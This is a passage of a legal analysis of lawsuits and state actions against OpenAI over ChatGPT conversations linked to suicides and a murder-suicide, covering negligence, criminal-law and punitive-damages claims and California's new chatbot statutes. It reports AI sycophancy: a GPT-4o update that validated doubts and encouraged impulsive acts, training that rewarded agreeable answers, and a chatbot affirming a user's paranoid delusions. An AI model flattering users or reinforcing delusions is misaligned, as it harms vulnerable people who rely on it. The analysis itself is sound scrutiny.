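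The most serious allegation about this period is the Raines' claim that, after May 2024, OpenAI's internal reports showed a sharp rise in conversations involving self-harm and psychosis. This allegation also has the least public support, and the Raines make it "on information and belief", meaning they think it is true but do not have direct knowledge of it. If such reports emerge in discovery, the families could show that OpenAI knew of the danger while Adam was still alive.

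### The flags on users' messages

According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation software gave 181 of Adam's 377 flagged messages a score above 50% for self-harm. It is unclear whether OpenAI's systems produced those scores at the time or the lawyers generated them later. The Raines allege that OpenAI had tools to intervene and chose not to use them in cases of self-harm.

In its August 2025 post, OpenAI said that its software automatically blocked replies that broke the safety rules, with stronger protection for minors. It admitted that some harmful content had got through, usually because the software rated it as less serious than it was. This admission supports a claim of carelessness better than one of deliberate neglect. A careful company would have measured how often its software missed dangerous replies, and OpenAI has not said when it began doing so.

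The same post shows that human review was possible. When OpenAI's software detected a user planning to hurt someone else, it sent the conversation to a small team that could ban the account or, if the threat was imminent, refer the case to the police. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing users' privacy. In the First County Bank case, if this process was operating at the time, the estate can ask why it did not stop Stein-Erik Soelberg.

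OpenAI could probably afford to have people review the most alarming self-harm conversations. The company later estimated that 1.2 million users a week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If each reviewer read 50 conversations a day, five days a week, OpenAI would need about 4,800 reviewers to read one conversation from each of these users. Reviewing only the most alarming 6%, roughly the share of Adam's flagged messages that scored above 90%, would take fewer than 300. Reviewers would still have to decide whom to contact, often without knowing where the user was, and a mistaken police visit can do harm.

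### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's fullest account of its own mistakes is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which concerns an update to GPT-4o that the company finished releasing on 25 April 2025. According to this account, the updated model began to validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI started to withdraw the update on 28 April.

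Part of the cause was a change in how OpenAI trained the model. OpenAI improves a model by scoring its answers and adjusting it to produce more that score well. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer agreeable answers, so OpenAI believes the change weakened another score that had limited flattery. It also said that ChatGPT's memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happened generally.

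OpenAI had tests for answers about suicide, but none before release that specifically measured sycophancy. It had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but its pre-release checks did not yet include that work. Some expert testers said the new model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because other results looked good and trial users liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

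OpenAI's own account is strong evidence that its testing process was weak. Its value in each case depends on when the person died. Adam died before OpenAI published it, so his parents can use it mainly to show that OpenAI had known about sycophancy for some time and had not tested for it. Amaurie Lacey died on 2 June 2025, a month after publication. By then OpenAI had publicly acknowledged that sycophancy could raise mental health concerns and that many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. His father can ask what OpenAI did about those risks between publishing the account and Amaurie's death.

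OpenAI can point out that it withdrew the update within days, explained what had gone wrong and promised to block future releases with similar problems. A jury could see that as reasonable care after a mistake, but would be less likely to if the restored version of GPT-4o had many of the same faults. In August 2025, Futurism quoted OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise "signs of delusion or emotional dependency".

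Later that month, OpenAI said its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line at first, then give an unsafe answer after many messages. OpenAI wrote that it had learned this "over time" but gave no date. The Raines say it must have known either from its tests in 2024 or from the months that followed. If it learned this from the tests, that would help the Raines much more, because it would mean OpenAI knew about the problem when it released GPT-4o.

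The Raines also say, incorrectly, that OpenAI acknowledged no safety problems until they sued. OpenAI had written about sycophancy and mental health in May. The complaint quotes Altman saying that teenagers treat ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach", so OpenAI had reason to know that minors used it for support. But the complaint does not date the remark, which is evidence of what Altman knew before Adam's death only if he made it by then.

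### What OpenAI changed

In September 2025, a week after its post on long conversations, OpenAI announced parental controls and a plan to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* promised both within a month. Age prediction followed in January 2026. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work* said that an alert to an adult's chosen contact would arrive soon. OpenAI has since launched it as Trusted Contact.

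| Measure | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Parental controls | A parent links accounts with a teenager, chooses settings and receives safety alerts | The family has to set them up |
| Age prediction | Software estimates from account activity whether a user is under 18 and applies stricter settings | It can misjudge someone's age |
| Routing | ChatGPT passes a sensitive conversation to a reasoning model | Software must first recognise the conversation as sensitive |
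| Trusted Contact | An adult names someone to receive a notification in a crisis | The adult has to choose a contact beforehand |
| Crisis messages | A message such as "Help is available" appears when software detects distress | The user can ignore it |
| Safety summaries | A separate model writes short notes about earlier signs of danger, which ChatGPT can use later | The notes can omit something or contain mistakes |

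The crisis messages described in OpenAI's *Crisis helpline support in ChatGPT* make it easier to contact trained staff but do not alert anyone. Only parental controls and Trusted Contact bring in another person without a further decision by the user. In October 2025 the Raines complained that the parental controls did not tell parents when a child discussed suicide. In its February statement, OpenAI says parents do receive safety notifications. The Raines also cite a *Washington Post* reporter who got around the controls within minutes.

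OpenAI's tests suggest that its newer models behave much better. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an update had led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, the new version of GPT-5 met those standards 92% of the time, against 27% for the August version, according to *OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly*. Because OpenAI chose these conversations for their difficulty, the scores don't show how often ordinary replies were unsafe. The size of the improvement in about two months suggests that OpenAI could have made faster progress earlier if it had given the problem more attention.

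Safety summaries address the Raines' complaint that ChatGPT remembered personal details but did not use them to recognise an emergency. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported that the company's latest changes had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. Across separate conversations, the improvement was 39% for GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. Evaluators rated the summaries' accuracy 4.34 out of 5 on average.

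OpenAI did not publish the starting scores for those improvements. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, which would leave very different numbers of unsafe replies. The tests also used simulated crises, so they measure ChatGPT's replies, not whether fewer people die.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored it for paying users within days because many of them missed it. In October, Altman wrote that OpenAI had reduced the serious mental health risks and could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". He promised a new version with more of the personality people had liked in GPT-4o, for users who wanted it. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

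Mathias Habib's case may test that claim. If his three months of conversations ended with his death in April 2026, much of that period was after OpenAI retired GPT-4o. His family would then have to prove a fault in a newer model, and evidence about the rushed 2024 launch would be of little help. They could instead argue that by then OpenAI had known about the danger for longer and had more tools to prevent it.

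### Using the later changes as evidence

Under California's Evidence Code, a plaintiff generally cannot use a precaution that the defendant took after an accident to prove negligence. This limits a family's natural argument that if OpenAI could build a safeguard after a death, it could have built it before. Without the rule, companies might hesitate to fix dangerous products for fear of helping the people suing them.

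The limit does not apply to strict liability. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court let the jury hear that a manufacturer had changed the metal in a vehicle's gearbox after an accident. The court thought that a company making thousands of products would not leave them dangerous, and risk many more lawsuits, just to avoid creating evidence in one case.

The Raines could therefore show jurors the parental controls to support their design claim if Schulman treats ChatGPT as a product. If he rules that it is a service, they would probably lose both the claim and that use of the evidence. They could still try to introduce the controls for another purpose, such as contradicting an OpenAI witness who said that parental alerts were impossible in early 2025.

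OpenAI introduced parental controls after Adam Raine's death but before Mathias Habib's, so they are not a later fix in the Habibs' case. The families can also argue that when OpenAI wrote that it had ignored its testers' doubts, it was admitting what it knew before a release rather than announcing a new precaution.

Some of OpenAI's later changes are better evidence than others that a safer design was feasible earlier. OpenAI announced parental controls a week after the Raines sued and launched them within weeks. Linking two accounts and sending an alert requires no major scientific advance, so OpenAI could almost certainly have offered a simple version before Adam died. This is less clear for safety summaries and the 2026 test scores, which depend on newer models. The families also have to show that the missing safeguard would have made a difference, and an optional parental control could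 have helped Adam only if his parents had turned it on.

### The claims based on criminal law

Section 401(a) of California's Penal Code makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage another person to commit suicide. Under Section 192(b), involuntary manslaughter includes causing a death through a lawful but dangerous act done "without due caution and circumspection". The November 2025 plaintiffs use these statutes in civil claims, so they need neither a criminal conviction nor proof of a crime beyond reasonable doubt.

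To benefit from the presumption of carelessness, a family must prove that the defendant broke a law, that this caused the death, that the law aims to prevent that kind of death, and that the person who died was among those it protects. The last two are easy to show for the law on aiding suicide. The main dispute will be over whether OpenAI broke that law.

The word "deliberately" is a serious obstacle for the Raines. In the *McCollum* case over Ozzy Osbourne's music, the court read the statute to require active and intentional participation in the events leading to a particular suicide. The Raines argue that a therapist or teacher who wrote ChatGPT's messages would face prosecution. That may be true, but a therapist would have understood the messages and known who was reading them. OpenAI's engineers made decisions affecting millions of users and had probably never heard of Adam. ChatGPT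 did reply to him, but software cannot have criminal intent.

A court can attribute an employee's intent to a company, but the families must first show that an employee meant to help someone die. They cannot establish that intent by combining the engineers' decisions with the software's record of a conversation. OpenAI's rules also prohibited encouraging self-harm, which is evidence against such an intent. The statute requires deliberate help with a suicide, which is different from the "deliberate and voluntary decision" to release a dangerous product that Tech Justice Law attributes to OpenAI.

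The families would have a better argument if they found that someone at OpenAI had seen ChatGPT encouraging a particular user to die and let it continue, but there is no public evidence of that. The Raines face the same difficulty in their unfair competition claim.

Manslaughter fits the allegations better because it requires no intent to kill. But it requires criminal negligence, which is far worse than ordinary carelessness and amounts to a disregard for human life. If the Shamblins could prove that, they would already have proved ordinary negligence, so the presumption would add little. Accusing OpenAI of manslaughter may attract attention and put pressure on the company, but it makes the case harder to prove.

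### Altman's personal liability

In *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986), the California Supreme Court explained when the people who run an organisation are personally liable. The board of a housing complex had ordered a resident to disconnect outdoor lights she had installed after a burglary, and an intruder attacked her. The court said the board members could be liable if they had directed or taken part in the careless conduct, or if they knew or should have known of a danger under their control and unreasonably failed to act.

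The allegation that Altman overruled safety staff is important because it describes a decision he made himself. The Florida Attorney General, who is also suing Altman, says he "personally directed" ChatGPT's design and safety policies, in wording close to the Raines'. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) uses the same quotation about the launch party as the Raines. This repetition does not make the allegation more certain, because the lawyers may all be relying on the same few news reports.

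In another complaint, for the survivor Michael Lines, Tech Justice Law quotes OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", and its former technology chief, Mira Murati, accusing him of "creating chaos". Such testimony could damage Altman's credibility if he testified, but it would not show that he knew about the risk of suicide. California also generally does not let plaintiffs use a person's character to prove what he did on a particular occasion.

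The deaths also came long after the launch. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since the launch, so the version Adam used in April 2025 was not the one staff had tested in a hurry 11 months earlier. OpenAI could argue that this breaks the link between Altman's decision and Adam's death. The Raines could answer that every update gave the company another chance to test long conversations. That is a good argument against the company, but it implicates Altman personally only if he helped decide how to test those updates.

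### Punitive damages

California allows punitive damages for malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes despicable conduct by someone who knows that it endangers others and consciously disregards the danger. The plaintiff must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than "more likely than not". If the defendant is a company, the plaintiff must also show that an officer, a director or a manager with real power over company policy committed the misconduct, authorised it or approved it afterwards, so an engineer's mistake would not be enough.

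Punitive damages are generally unavailable in a wrongful death claim, so the Raines seek them through the claims Adam could have brought himself. The Constitution also limits the size of an award. The US Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation will be acceptable.

*Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), an appeal over the Ford Pinto, shows the kind of evidence that can succeed. Ford's crash tests had revealed that the car's fuel tank was dangerous in a rear collision. Managers knew that inexpensive changes would make it safer but left them out to save money. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge reduced to $3.5 million, and the appeals court upheld the reduced award.

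On the public evidence, ordinary negligence by OpenAI is much easier to argue than malice. The account of the April 2025 update shows managers putting users' approval ahead of their testers' doubts, but the testers had said that the model felt wrong, not that it could lead to a death. Privacy, the company's reason for not reporting self-harm to the police, is also a real consideration, even if a jury decides that the company struck the wrong balance.

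Internal records could change that. The closest equivalent to Ford's crash tests would be a report from before Adam's death showing that GPT-4o gave suicidal users harmful help in long conversations, along with a senior manager's decision not to fix it because that would reduce use. For later deaths, the families already have some evidence of what Altman knew. In September 2025 he estimated that about 1,500 people a week had probably discussed suicide with ChatGPT and then died. After that, he could not claim to be unaware of the danger, though he could cite the safeguards OpenAI was adding as evidence that he had not disregarded it.

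## Should juries, regulators or legislators set the rule?

A San Francisco jury would decide what OpenAI should have done for one person who had already died. The families' lawyers think such verdicts will push companies to build safer chatbots. State attorneys general, who enforce consumer law, have begun suing OpenAI on behalf of the public. OpenAI says it favours industry-wide policies, which would mostly have to come from legislators.

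Some people support more than one approach. Matthew Bergman, who represents several of the families, welcomed the state suits as the most significant coordinated action by states against an AI company, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

### Damages and evidence

The case for private suits is that a company that must pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, even if no official has noticed the danger. Relatives know the person who died and have a strong motive to persist. They can also use discovery to demand internal records that a journalist could not obtain.

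The suits have already made a lot of evidence public, and the states have used it. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa's petition cites suits by parents. Florida's complaint discusses Adam Raine, Joshua Enneking, Samuel Nelson and Allan Brooks. But the best-known evidence came from users' own devices, and no internal OpenAI records appear to have become public through discovery in the San Francisco cases. A settlement could keep such records private. Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI settled before its evidence could be tested in open court.

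The financial incentive is hard to judge before any verdict. If each of the 33 plaintiffs won $6 million, as K.G.M. did against Meta and YouTube, OpenAI would owe $198 million. Florida puts OpenAI's valuation at more than $850 billion, so that would be about 0.02% of its value. Larger punitive awards or hundreds more suits would raise that share. Bad publicity may matter more than the money, since OpenAI announced parental controls a week after the Raines sued.

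Damages can also be too low or too high for the harm caused, because each family must prove causation separately. In the earlier example of a rise from 100 suicides to 130, OpenAI would pay nothing for the 30 extra deaths if the families had only that statistic. If suicides rose to 250 instead, it could have to pay for all 250 deaths despite causing only 150. Transcripts and medical records would reduce these errors, but a regulator could base a penalty on the number of extra deaths without deciding which ones they were.

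### The Soelberg cases

Two suits over the same events show another weakness of private litigation. Police say Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in August 2025. He had earlier posted hours of video of his conversations with ChatGPT. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports that the chatbot told him he was not mentally ill and agreed that his mother was monitoring him. The public chats contain no specific discussion of killing himself or his mother, and Adams's estate says OpenAI refused to provide the full history.

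First County Bank, which is suing in San Francisco for Adams's estate, also accuses Microsoft of approving GPT-4o's release despite knowing that OpenAI had cut safety testing short. Emily Lyons, who administers Soelberg's estate, sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court later in December 2025. She alleges that ChatGPT convinced Soelberg his mother was trying to kill him. The two estates make the same seven claims, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

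In March 2026 OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the federal suit under the *Colorado River* doctrine, which allows a federal court to defer to a state case that is likely to resolve the same dispute. Seeborg refused in April because he had "substantial doubt" that the state case would do so. Both estates have to prove that GPT-4o encouraged delusions, but Adams's also has to prove that it encouraged violence against others in a way that caused her death, and Soelberg's that it encouraged self-harm in a way that caused his. A verdict on Adams's death could therefore leave open whether GPT-4o caused Soelberg's.

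His reasoning is persuasive, but it lets two courts reach conflicting results. Seeborg could decide ChatGPT is a product under California law while Judge Schulman decides it is a service, and neither ruling would bind the other judge. Two juries could also disagree about whether the same conversations worsened Soelberg's delusions.

The first final judgment might affect the other case. California law sometimes bars a party that fully argued an issue and lost from contesting it again against a new opponent. If Adams's estate proved that GPT-4o was defective because it reinforced delusions, Soelberg's estate could try to hold OpenAI to that finding. If OpenAI won, it probably could not use the result against Soelberg's estate, because that estate had no chance to argue in the first case.

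### The states' suits

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in Highlands County, also names Altman as a defendant. Four of its ten counts rely on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The state accuses OpenAI of deceiving consumers about safety, engaging in unfair and unconscionable practices, and collecting data from children under 13 without proper parental consent. The other six counts allege negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance.

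Florida wants the court to stop practices the state calls unlawful, restrict the collection of children's data and bar OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks. It also wants damages and penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. Separately, state prosecutors are conducting a criminal investigation over the Florida State University shooting, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

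On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix found that the eight states share lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents. They also object to its use of children's data.

The states are suing OpenAI under different laws. *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* (Carolino, 2026) lists Iowa's Consumer Fraud Act, the Kansas Consumer Protection Act and three Nebraska statutes, including one on the design of online services for children. Montana also brings claims under its privacy law. *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the states want changes to ChatGPT, stronger protections for users,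 civil penalties and damages. Some also want limits on self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that the models share human values.

Kansas Attorney General Kris Kobach argues that states should act because they can move quickly, while Congress has been deliberating about AI for more than a year. His Iowa counterpart, Brenna Bird, objects to OpenAI deciding for itself how much harm is tolerable. She quoted Altman's remark to Politico that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to choose. Altman's general point is reasonable, since nearly every useful product hurts someone, and California's risk-benefit test allows for that. Bird's better argument is that the company selling the product should not have the final say on whether its benefits justify the harm.

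OpenAI replied that it had built age-specific protections that many other AI products lack. In August 2026 it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger protections around suicide. Fortune noted that the states' allegations may all concern events before then, but the watchdog group Common Sense Media said in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended. West Virginia's attorney general went too far in saying that ChatGPT has "no guardrails" for conversations about suicide, since even the Raines acknowledge that it offered their son crisis resources.

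These suits are not entirely separate from private litigation. Steven Blankinship, Iowa's chief deputy attorney general, recommended hiring the law firm Kibler Fowler & Cave for the state's OpenAI investigation on a contingent fee, so its payment would depend on the outcome. This arrangement lets a state take on a rich company at little initial cost, but it may also give the lawyers a reason to prefer a large payment to a better safeguard. The attorney general therefore needs to keep control of any settlement.

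### How proving deception differs from proving causation

Under the Florida law, an act is deceptive if it is "likely to mislead" a consumer acting reasonably, to that consumer's detriment. Florida cites OpenAI's claim that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". To show that the claim was deceptive, the state could use the advertisement, OpenAI's test results and evidence of what parents understood. It would not have to prove that any teenager would have lived if ChatGPT had replied differently.

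| | A family's negligence claim over a death | Florida's deception claim |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct in dispute | How OpenAI designed and tested ChatGPT | What OpenAI told consumers or left out |
| Proof about harm | Carelessness was a substantial factor in this death | The statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers to their detriment |
| Most useful evidence | The person's transcripts and medical history | Advertisements, test results and consumers' understanding |
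| Money | Compensation for the family | Civil penalties, with other relief possible |

The deception claim also avoids two of the disputes in San Francisco. Florida's statute covers both goods and services, so the state does not need a ruling that ChatGPT is a product. The complaint calls it a product in some passages and an online service in others. The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising, and Section 230 does not cover a company's statements about itself. Florida loses some of this second advantage when it argues that ChatGPT's emotional language and use of "I" are deceptive, because it is then objecting to ChatGPT's replies rather than OpenAI's statements about itself.

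The maximum penalty depends on how a court counts violations. OpenAI would owe at most $10,000 if the court treated one misleading campaign as a single violation, but up to $100 million if it counted each of 10,000 misled users separately.

But a ruling on deception might not make ChatGPT much safer. OpenAI could comply by changing its advertisements and adding warnings, without changing how the model talks to a suicidal person. Florida needs its other claims to challenge the design. In one unfairness count, the state says the injuries were substantial, that benefits to consumers did not outweigh them, and that users could not reasonably have avoided them. That argument requires evidence of how much harm ChatGPT causes, which researchers have barely measured. For its negligence and product claims, Florida also has to connect OpenAI's conduct to actual injuries, much as the families do.

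### The Meta settlement

In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add stronger child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. The agreement ended a trial over teenagers' social media addiction and settled claims by nearly every state. Bernard and Hendrix say that many of the claims against OpenAI resemble those against Meta.

The payment is about 3,000 times K.G.M.'s award, and the safety measures apply to people who never sued. This is good evidence that states acting together can get results that families suing one at a time would find difficult to achieve. Private and public cases may also have strengthened each other. Juries in New Mexico and California had awarded a combined $381 million in March, according to TNW (2026), so Meta had reason to fear more trials.

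The states suing OpenAI so far have less bargaining power than those in the 2023 litigation against Meta, which involved 42 attorneys general. Only nine are suing OpenAI, and eight of them are Republicans. More could sue, as Uko reports in *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition* that 42 attorneys general joined an investigation of the company in June 2026, though it has made no finding of wrongdoing.

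A settlement also leaves the law unclear. Meta's agreement does not bind OpenAI or decide whether a chatbot is a product. Its safety measures also did not apply to other social media companies, so Meta quickly urged competitors to adopt similar ones. A company that is alone in accepting limits may lose users to a less careful rival.

### California's statutes

Legislation can solve that problem by setting the same duties for every company before anyone is hurt. OpenAI made a version of this argument when it told reporters that it wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company", according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). A legislature could also decide whether a chatbot company must alert someone when a user is in danger. Without such a law, Schulman has to work out the answer from cases about pastors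 and universities.

California has already passed two relevant laws. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both on 13 October 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026.

**SB 243** regulates companion chatbots. Operators must have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and operators must publish its details. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Someone injured by a violation can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

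The law probably covers ChatGPT. It defines a companion chatbot as one that gives humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. ChatGPT's memory and warm tone fit that description. The law exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. OpenAI could stress that most people use ChatGPT for practical tasks, but the word "only" makes that a weak defence.

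SB 243 will not help most of the early plaintiffs. California courts presume that a new law does not apply to past events unless the legislature clearly says it does, and the early deaths were in 2025. Mathias Habib died after the law took effect, but he lived in Lebanon. The statute defines an operator as someone who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in California. OpenAI meets that definition, but it could argue that its duties extend only to users in California.

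The law also sets a fairly low minimum. It does not require a chatbot to end a conversation or notify a parent. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, so the referral rule alone might have changed little for him. The broader duty to prevent harmful content could have mattered more. But the law leaves companies to design their own protocols, and a jury may still have to decide whether one was adequate.

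A stricter bill, AB 1064, would have barred children's access to any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or pose certain other dangers. Newsom vetoed it on the day he signed SB 243, saying that it could amount to a ban on minors' use of such products. Legislators, like jurors, must therefore weigh preventing rare disasters against preserving a tool that many people find useful.

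**AB 316** bars a defendant that developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI therefore could not excuse itself by saying that ChatGPT was "on its own", as Bergman put it. But the law expressly preserves arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. Those are OpenAI's main arguments against the Raines, so the law would not weaken its defence much.

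It is less certain whether AB 316 applies to deaths in 2025. In *Evangelatos v. Superior Court* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that a new rule on sharing damages did not cover people injured before it took effect. OpenAI could cite that decision, and the families could reply that AB 316 only controls what a defendant may argue at a trial held after 2025. Courts generally apply new trial procedures to old events, unless the change alters the legal consequences of what someone did. The dispute may never matter, because OpenAI can defend itself without the argument AB 316 forbids.

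OpenAI might try to use compliance with SB 243 as a defence in later cases. In *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993), a baby became severely ill after taking aspirin with a warning label in English, which his mother could not read. The California Supreme Court held that the manufacturer did not have to add a Spanish warning, because legislators and regulators were better placed than courts to decide which languages to require. The families have a good answer, because SB 243 states that its duties add to those under other laws. A jury could therefore still find that a careful company would have done more than the statute required.

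### Proposals in Congress

In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI developers in federal court over defective designs and missing warnings. The bill would treat AI systems as products, which would answer the question that has divided trial judges in the social media cases. Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* reports that another Senate bill, introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors.

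More recently, senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for the misuse of advanced AI models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They were mainly concerned about cyberattacks by AI agents, so a resulting law might not help families whose relatives died after talking to a chatbot. None of these proposals appears to have become law.

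Other federal proposals would override state laws on AI. Supporters argue that companies cannot sensibly follow 50 different sets of rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That November, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose another attempt. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for draft legislation to override them, with an exception for child safety. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Congress does not appear to have passed a general override.

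The wording of any override could determine which of the families' claims survive. A federal law displaces certain state "requirements" for medical devices, and in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the US Supreme Court held that these include duties under negligence and strict liability as well as state regulations. The injured patient therefore could not bring those claims. If Congress used similar language for AI, it could end many of the San Francisco claims without mentioning them. An exception for child safety might protect the Raines' case but not the Shamblins', because Zane Shamblin was 23.
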